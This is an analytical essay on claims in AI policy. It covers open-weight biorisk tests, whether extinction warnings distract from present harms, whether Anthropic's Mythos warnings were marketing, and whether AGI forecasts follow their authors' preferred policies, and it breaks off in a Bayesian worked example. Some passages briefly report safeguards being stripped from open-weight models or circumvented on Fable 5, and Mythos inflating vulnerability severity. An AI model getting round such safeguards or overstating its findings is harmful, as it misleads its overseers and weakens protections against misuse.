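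In August 2025 OpenAI stood to gain from the same claim, because it was releasing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats. The retrained model still scored below o3, which OpenAI rated below its high-risk level. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but the test, unlike the classroom exercise, could have come out the other way. The test's main limit is that someone may later find a better way to retrain the model, and OpenAI can't recall it.

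These results don't show how much of the danger comes from a model being open. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, and most of those models were closed. If closed models give the same help, releasing an open one adds less risk. That added risk should grow as closed models become better protected. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, and it blocked them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it on their own computers. But the users Anthropic described were scientists, so their cases provide little evidence about how much models help novices.

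A country that restricts its own open-weight models also can't remove those that others have released. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open-weight models. Some other precautions work regardless of where an attacker gets information. For instance, Soice and colleagues recommended that companies screen all synthetic DNA orders, which would be sensible even if AI models gave attackers no additional help.

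### What the early advocates could have known

The claim has more support now than it had in 2023, but that doesn't make the 2023 experiments any better. Some of its early advocates had good reasons for it besides those experiments. Anthropic had found that larger models knew more about dangerous biology, and developers were clearly going to build larger ones. People had removed the safeguards from some open-weight models within days of their release. Readers of 1a3orn's essay added that a model good enough to speed up medical research would probably also be useful for harmful biology. Together these points justified testing future models carefully before releasing their weights, since nobody could reverse the release.

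They did not show how soon the danger would arrive. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk they would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. Models did improve on tests of written knowledge, as he expected. But in the summer of 2025, two years after his testimony, the best models were still giving novices bad advice in the laboratory, so his warning about practical help looks early. Whether it was right by the summer of 2026 is unknown, because the large laboratory trial used older models.

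The most accurate advocates said that the effect was small but likely to grow, as Anthropic did in 2023. Those who presented the classroom exercise as a demonstration were partly right about where the technology was heading, but the exercise wasn't evidence for it. Their critics were right about the exercise, but some also concluded, with no better evidence, that models would never add much to what a search engine provides.

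## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some people warn that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Many critics of the AI industry reply that these warnings distract from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, workplace surveillance and deepfake pornography. This argument is convenient for researchers and campaigners who work on present harms, because they compete with safety campaigners for grants, press coverage and seats at hearings.

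The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is also convenient for some AI companies. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate problems. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, and many safety campaigners wanted to restrict them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debating extinction an absurd use of the public's time.

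### The case that attention is limited

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The journal Nature responded in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In passages the AI Now Institute reproduces, Nature argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to build one, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation and leaving others out. The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply.

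*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) suggests that extinction warnings might distract from present harms because governments have limited attention, money and political capital. They could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but they usually have to choose. In summer 2023, the White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies that applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so the companies promised little about products already on sale. When Altman testified to Congress, he proposed licensing future systems and, in O'Shaughnessy's account, brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

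O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the strongest version of the claim in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He thinks the distraction is deliberate. He argues that by warning of a catastrophe that only they understand, AI companies make themselves indispensable and make ordinary regulation look trivial. Meanwhile, software tracks the movements and bathroom breaks of warehouse workers, and content moderators in poor countries suffer trauma from viewing child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He adds that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, have funded research on superintelligence and helped its advocates into government.

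### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

If extinction warnings distract the public, people who have just read some should be less worried about present harms than people who have not. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

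Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The political scientists had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

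The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines. A negative number in the last three rows would support the distraction claim.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
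| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the February figure in the second remained statistically significant. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. They did not consistently make people less worried about anything else, and in February they seem to have raised concern about immediate harm as well.

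The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment measured the effect again with a larger sample and found a slight rise, with a margin of error that allows for a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale but not much more. Averaged over the two months, the changes are small: the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by about 0.15 points, and their perceived likelihood rose by about 0.2.

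In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is strange if they took extinction literally, so the impact scale may have measured something vaguer than intended.

Hoes does not seem to have wanted to vindicate the people issuing the warnings, since she called existential threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. In the University of Zurich's press release, she concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. This caution is warranted because five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people call every risk serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which ones to discuss.

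Other evidence suggests that extinction does not grip people much. The Centre for Future Generations tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective. A safety campaigner who wants public support therefore has a reason to talk more about present harms.

### Agendas, grants and coverage

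*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open how extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. There is less evidence on these effects.

The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if those processes produce results, but a summit attracts ministers and press coverage that they do not.

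President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, is more ambiguous evidence. O'Sullivan acknowledges that it addressed civil rights, labour and discrimination, but points out that its toughest obligations fell on developers of very large models. Whether that amounts to distraction depends on what the order would have contained if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. It might have had tougher rules on software that manages workers, or it might never have been issued.

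California's SB 1047 is also a counterexample to Nature's concern that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation. The bill was aimed at catastrophic risks, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. If warnings of catastrophe reliably protected the industry from regulation, its investors would have had little reason to fight a bill based on them.

Funders continued to support work on present harms after the extinction warnings of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The warnings may even have increased this funding, if donors gave more because they feared that extinction was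 getting too much attention. But grants can take a long time to reflect a change in priorities, so these figures are weak evidence about later years.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after extinction warnings filled the news in spring 2023. But ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so these searches might have risen even more without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same problem with the critics' claim that extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment. ChatGPT could have caused the boom, and the boom could then have made people worry about extinction.

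So the public does not seem to be distracted, but particular forums sometimes are. The more important underlying dispute is about how large the extinction risk is. Few people would call it a distraction to discuss a one in ten chance of everyone dying within a few decades, and hardly anyone would want a summit on a danger they were sure was imaginary. O'Shaughnessy at least addressed the size of the risk in 2023, when he doubted that superintelligence was near, partly because developers might run out of good training text and because chatbots made basic mistakes. Those doubts are less convincing now that AI does a growing share of AI research, but he was right to argue about that question.

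### Whether the warnings are marketing

A related claim is that AI companies warn about their products to sell them. This explains fairly well which dangers they prefer to discuss. A company makes its model sound very capable by saying it might overpower humanity, but faulty by saying it unfairly rejects loan applications.

AI companies' commercial interests can't explain where the warnings came from. O'Sullivan himself traces the story of superintelligence back to the 1950s. He credits the computer scientist John von Neumann with the idea that machines might improve their own design, and follows it to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Commercial interests also don't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers.

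The claim that such warnings are marketing was made most fully in 2026, when Anthropic said its Mythos models were too dangerous to release widely. Neowin quotes Altman comparing the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The comparison largely concedes the danger, because it assumes that the bomb exists. Altman was a direct competitor, but people with less to gain were also sceptical. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos, "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws that attackers can exploit, and complained that Anthropic would not release details.

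Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but only one was real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), quoted by bubbles.town, that the hype was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence of a significant advance over earlier tools. But other tools had already examined curl, so there may have been little left to find. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

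If Anthropic would have described Mythos as dangerous for commercial reasons whether or not it was, the description alone should barely change anyone's opinion. Treating the description as proof that Mythos was harmless, however, would be the genetic fallacy. Testing whether a model can break into a simulated network provides stronger evidence, because the owner's desire for publicity doesn't make the network easier to break into.

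Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 16 for the next best model. In April, it failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version had completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate one in 6 of 10. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likens beating such weakly defended networks to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but still calls Mythos "a big deal".

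These results establish that Mythos could hack, but it is less clear how unusual it was. In February, the institute had estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos substantially exceeded that trend, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic itself was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting vulnerabilities. Withholding a model does less good once rivals catch up, even though the model is no safer.

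Anthropic's own numbers were the most inflated part of its case. By late May, the company said it and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 vulnerabilities in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public record nearly five months after the project began. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. The record listed only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

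Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his arithmetic. His suspicion that many findings are false has weaker support. He notes that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed, but more than 2,000 were still with maintainers, and repairing a real flaw takes longer than dismissing a false one. As he suggests, the inflated severity ratings may also be due more to careless instructions to the model than to marketing.

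Even a fully accurate count would not show that Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos, because that also depended on whether safeguards could prevent misuse. In May the company said that nobody, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. In June it released a Mythos-class model called Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares, according to Fortune (2026). Commercial motives could explain that timing, but so could the safeguards having taken until June to build.

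Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* recounts that somebody soon found a way around the safeguards, and that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. The company protested that the method had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. Anthropic had spent the spring stressing how dangerous its models were, and now it was arguing that a particular danger was small. Each argument suited the company at the time, but both could be true, because getting around one safeguard doesn't necessarily unlock everything a model can do.

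Martin said in April that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Two months later, the government took the danger so seriously that Anthropic lost the use of its best product.

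## Whether AI forecasts follow the policies their authors favour

Many AI policies make sense only if AGI arrives within a certain time. An official who expects it in three years has a strong reason to keep chips from China now, while one who expects it in thirty might prefer to sell them and protect American companies' market share. Such forecasts take years to prove wrong, so an official risks little by leaning toward the date that suits a favoured policy.

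### What officials in two administrations expected

Transformer reports that the idea that AGI was close caught on in Washington after ChatGPT came out during the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan was one of the officials behind the chip controls and later advised Biden on AI. In March 2025, after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that systems fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency.

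Some of Trump's advisers disagreed. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His colleague David Sacks wanted Chinese AI systems to run on American chips.

Each forecast fits the policy it accompanied. But the pattern comes from a few public remarks, and Transformer describes Trump's officials as divided about AGI.

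The fit could mean that officials based their policies on their forecasts, as one would hope. They could also have chosen a policy first and then found the matching forecast persuasive. Or each president could have appointed people who already believed the forecast and favoured the policy.

The order of events is some evidence that the forecasts followed the policy. The chip controls were introduced in October 2022, and worry about AGI spread through the administration only afterwards. But ChatGPT was released the month after the controls and changed the forecasts of many people who had no opinion on chips. The few officials who did the key work, such as Jason Matheny, who had a background in existential risk, may also have thought about AGI much earlier.

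The difference between the two administrations' forecasts probably comes mostly from whom they appointed. Matheny and Buchanan both came through a think tank funded by a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned against California's AI safety bill, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's advisers, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Presidents who recruit from such different places will get different forecasts even if no official changes their mind. But this doesn't explain why people at the think tank and the venture capital firm disagreed in the first place, which remains an open question since both organisations had causes to promote.

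The case of an official who changed their forecast while in office would be more revealing. If their chip policy changed soon afterwards, the forecast probably influenced it. The Trump administration tightened its chip controls in November 2026, as evidence for short timelines was accumulating. But the new rules closed a route through overseas data centres, which an official who expected AGI in 2050 might also have wanted to close.

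### Aschenbrenner's forecast and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In the essay he compared GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. He attributed much of the improvement to growth in compute and to better algorithms, and estimated that each was worth about a threefold increase in compute every year. Together they gave roughly a tenfold increase a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He reasoned that if this growth had produced the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the same growth again could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and better ways to use abilities they already had. He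 forecast that automated researchers would then speed up progress and produce superintelligence before the end of the decade.

His case for racing China depends heavily on these dates. He wrote that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military and economic advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. A reader who expected superintelligence in 2060 could agree about the advantage and still see no need for an emergency programme.

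Aschenbrenner's investment fund came very soon after his essay. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critique published by the website Lawfare that August, noted that he was already raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his thesis. The gap was short enough that he may have planned the two together, so the order in which they appeared doesn't show whether the fund influenced the forecast.

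Running a fund gives Aschenbrenner a reason to talk up AI, but also a reason to be right, since he and his clients lose money if he is wrong. Shares in chipmakers and energy companies can do well as long as companies keep building data centres, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040. His investments therefore give him a much stronger reason to be right about spending than about the date of AGI.

Some scholars think investment explains AGI forecasts in general. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that venture capital sustains belief in AGI through grand promises about a future so vague and distant that they are nearly impossible to verify. This describes much AI marketing reasonably well, but it fits *Situational Awareness* much less well, because Aschenbrenner named a year close enough that he could soon be proved wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves's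 paper is theoretical and analyses what AGI's promoters said, so it can't show whether anyone's forecast changed after they invested.

### The case against AGI by 2027

Kannegieter, who worked at a company that makes AI for farm machinery, argued that Aschenbrenner's timeline depended on several unsupported assumptions. One was that GPT-4 could be compared to a high-school student. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but it also invented legal cases and could not reliably do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. He thought that ranking people and models on a single scale of intelligence hid how differently they fail.

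He also denied that language models could reason. His best evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In July 2024, the highest score for any model was 43%, while humans averaged 84%. He warned that good public training data might run out by about 2028. He also warned that nobody had solved hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and that an AI doing research would soon be useless if it built new work on its own fabrications.

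Kannegieter thought AGI would take new methods and more time, but he did not say it was impossible. He pointed out that even with a ten-year delay, AGI would arrive well before the average date predicted by AI researchers.

### What had happened by late 2026

| Claim made in 2024 | Who made it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Aschenbrenner | Not yet true, but AI does a growing share of the work |
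| China's government will wake up to AGI and race for it | Aschenbrenner | No good evidence of a crash programme |
| Language models can't reason about unfamiliar problems | Kannegieter | Wrong on his own best test within five months |
| A shortage of data may hold back progress | Kannegieter | Progress has sped up, though 2028 has not arrived |
| Errors will keep models from doing research | Kannegieter | Models still make serious errors, but do useful research anyway |

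The claim about reasoning failed first, in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC using a very large amount of compute. Kannegieter had a stronger case when he wrote that scale alone would not produce AGI, because much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which trains models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Aschenbrenner could fairly call that a kind of unhobbling, so both can claim some credit.

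METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that models can complete, is the best-known yardstick for the speed of AI progress. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been about seven hours in November 2026. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

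A 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do whatever a professional does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task lengths are based on skilled people who are new to a project, who take longer than someone familiar with it. Most of the earlier tasks were also self-contained and could be checked by computer. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on some of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

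OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measured what agents did for the company's own researchers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks overall, including 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI profits from a reputation for capable agents, so it is mildly reassuring that it published the failures.

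At around 50% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon was about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026) emphasises this kind of gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's data overstate OpenAI's internal horizon by a factor of 33 and Google's by a factor of 41. For the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon automates its own development, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam has good reason to trust records of real research more than a benchmark, because real research is messier. But his largest ratios are evidence against the extrapolations from METR's measurements, not against the measurements themselves.

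That same month, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that events were several months *ahead* of *AI 2027*. He looked at how fast AI speeds up AI research, while Naam looked at the length of tasks that models finish reliably. Both could be right, and a reader who saw only one comparison would get a badly lopsided view of how accurate the scenario was.

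Mowshowitz relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to his summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR's researchers did see that evidence, so their estimate is much better than a company's word. But outsiders can't check how they derived the estimate from the evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

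Aschenbrenner's forecast of capabilities has held up better than Kannegieter's objections to it. Aschenbrenner's forecast about China has not, and he most wanted readers to act on the race. Buchanan's expectation is still open, since Trump's term runs until January 2029. Krishnan's statement that events had "effectively proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI looks worst, because nothing had disproved the idea and later evidence has mostly favoured it.

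None of this shows why anyone made their forecast. A person who adopted short timelines purely to attract investors would score as well as one who reached them by careful study.

### Who gains from an early or a late date

People use short timelines to argue for opposing policies. Aschenbrenner used them to argue for racing. Mowshowitz thinks that AI able to improve itself fully might be less than a year away, and reminds readers that "we could stop the labs". Rendall and colleagues also take seriously the prospect of AGI within a decade, but see it as a reason to avoid a race. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules alongside his company's account of rapid progress.

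When a China hawk and a campaigner for a pause agree that AGI is near, their agreement deserves about as much weight as agreement between two allies, because a near date makes both causes more urgent. A legislator might take it as unusually strong evidence because opponents don't often concede things to each other, but here neither is conceding anything.

Long timelines suit opponents of regulation, because rules for a technology thirty years away can wait, but they suit other people too. Kannegieter wanted policymakers to have more time for safety research and for building trust between countries. He feared that officials who thought the race would end within a few years could justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories, shutting out foreign researchers and banning some large models. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects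 to arrive gradually, and they also call for institutional reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

People on both sides can quote a reputable forecast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Kannegieter wrote that surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of automating AI research by 2060 and all labour by the 2100s. His figures appear to come from the same survey. The 2047 and 2100s dates differ mainly because one question asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations, although a machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job. Neither side misquoted the figures, but the discrepancy suggests that the experts had no firm view of the date, and saying so would have been less useful to either argument.

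### Forecasters who moved and forecasters who held firm

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has publicly changed his mind about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In July 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

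Patel's occupation did not change in that time, and he gave a reason anyone can examine. Exciting forecasts may attract listeners, but they would also have done so in 2025. He seems to have responded to evidence in an ordinary way, though he could have overreacted.

Ege Erdil's forecast has changed less. In April 2025, Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu for the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an episode whose title put AGI 30 years away. That month the two launched Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI models can learn to do jobs. In a November 2026 debate on the podcast, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would yield AI better than any human expert.

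It isn't obvious which forecast is better for his business, and critics could call either one convenient. Customers should pay more for training environments if they think automation is close, but a founder who expects automation to take fifteen years can more comfortably help to bring it about, because society will have time to adjust. Mechanize's launch announcement also listed Patel as an investor, so their shared stake in the company can't explain why their views differ so much.

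Some people who work on AI safety have published forecasts or revisions that were inconvenient for their cause. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt reported that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

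*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separated two conclusions that many readers of METR's work on Anthropic had treated as one. Davidson now thought it clear that AI would automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he was much less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. That would require better AI to provide more research labour, the extra labour to produce more research even with the same supply of chips, and the research to yield better AI. The doubling of speed was strong evidence about the labour, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. An advocate looking for the most frightening interpretation would not have drawn this distinction, although Davidson added that society could not handle even a twofold or threefold increase in the speed of progress.

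Ajeya Cotra had the opposite problem from Greenblatt. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the doubling rate METR reported in November, the 27-hour figure would rise to about 35 hours by the end of December, still within her January range. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but on these numbers her January forecast was better than she thought.

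Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their main conclusion while conceding points about capabilities. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an undated conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discussed Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because systems such as self-driving cars have to learn from failures in real conditions. In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called AI transformative, expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research. They still argued that people and organisations would set the pace of AI's effects.

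Kapoor and Narayanan's theory may be sound and have passed a hard test, or they may have retreated to claims that are harder to refute. METR's results on tasks that need judgement support them, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these results had not surprised him. He and Narayanan are known largely for their scepticism about AI hype, so it would be hard for them to abandon the theory. They could make it easier to test by saying how quickly some effect of AI, such as its contribution to economic growth, would have to appear for them to give it up.

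### What would show that advocacy moves forecasts

To find out whether taking a side changes a forecast, researchers would need dated forecasts from the same people before and after they took a job, a financial stake or a campaign role. They would also need forecasts from similar people who did not, because almost everyone's timelines have shortened. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040 between 2020 and 2022 while she worked for the same foundation, a change critics would have attributed to her job if she had joined an AI company in 2021.

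If people who joined AI companies moved their median date eight years earlier, and comparable people who stayed out moved theirs six years earlier, the estimated effect of joining would be two years. This difference would be hard to interpret. Some people join because their timelines have begun to shorten, and would have kept revising them anyway. Employees also see unreleased models, so their forecasts may change because they know more. Researchers could separate knowledge from bias by scoring the forecasts later, since better information should make them more accurate.

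Researchers could help with the first problem by comparing the forecasts of applicants who narrowly got a job with those of applicants who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be much alike apart from the job. The Horizon Fellowship, which places AI specialists in government, could ask all its applicants for forecasts, and AI companies could do the same.

The forecasters' own records fall well short of this. Patel and Greenblatt changed their views without any known change of role. Erdil's 2025 forecast became public in the month he launched his company, so it isn't a clear record of his views before the launch. Aschenbrenner's essay and fund came almost as close together. For the officials, there are only scattered remarks from after they had taken a position on chips. These records can't show whether advocacy changed anyone's forecast, or by how much.

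Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a different motive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Some writers had suspected that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Armstrong and Sotala compared dated predictions with each predictor's life expectancy and found no sign of this. Their result is mildly encouraging, but wanting to live forever is a different pressure from having to defend a position at work every day.

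The debating experiments suggest that any effect may be small. Suppose that taking a job in AI moves people's median forecast date by two years on average, and that individual revisions have a standard deviation of ten years. A study would then need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Anthropic alone employs thousands of people, so a study this large is feasible, provided someone records their forecasts before they start work.

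## How to weigh evidence chosen by an interested party

A legislator who has to vote on an AI bill this month must decide before she can see whose forecasts come true. Most of the evidence in front of her comes from people who want her vote. She can still learn from it, but how much she should learn depends on how they chose what to show her.

Suppose a bill would require AI companies to let outsiders test new models before release. A trade group opposes the bill and claims that outside testing typically delays a release by at least six months. Before hearing any evidence, a legislator gives this claim a 20% chance of being true. The group then tells her about a company that tried outside testing and released its model seven months late. Assume any one company has a 60% chance of a delay of at least six months if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false.

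### What one example is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% equals odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, which is 3, so the posterior odds are 0.25 times 3, or 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, and 0.75/1.75 is about 43%.

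That would be the right answer if a neutral researcher had picked the company without knowing how its testing went. The researcher could also have picked a company that had no long delay. The likelihood ratio would then have been 0.4/0.8, or one half, and the legislator's estimate would have dropped to 11%.

The trade group went looking for a delay. Suppose it asked five companies, whose experiences were independent, and planned to describe one long delay if it found any. The legislator now has to consider how likely the group was to find one. If the claim is true, the chance that all five companies avoided a long delay is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the group had about a 99% chance of finding an example. If the claim is false, the chance that all five avoided one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the group still had about a 67% chance. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.47, and the legislator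 should raise her estimate only to about 27%.

If the group had asked all five companies and found no long delay, the ratio would have been 1/32 and the probability of the claim would have fallen below 1%. She is unlikely to hear about that result, because the group would argue against the bill on other grounds.

### How the choice of evidence changes its meaning

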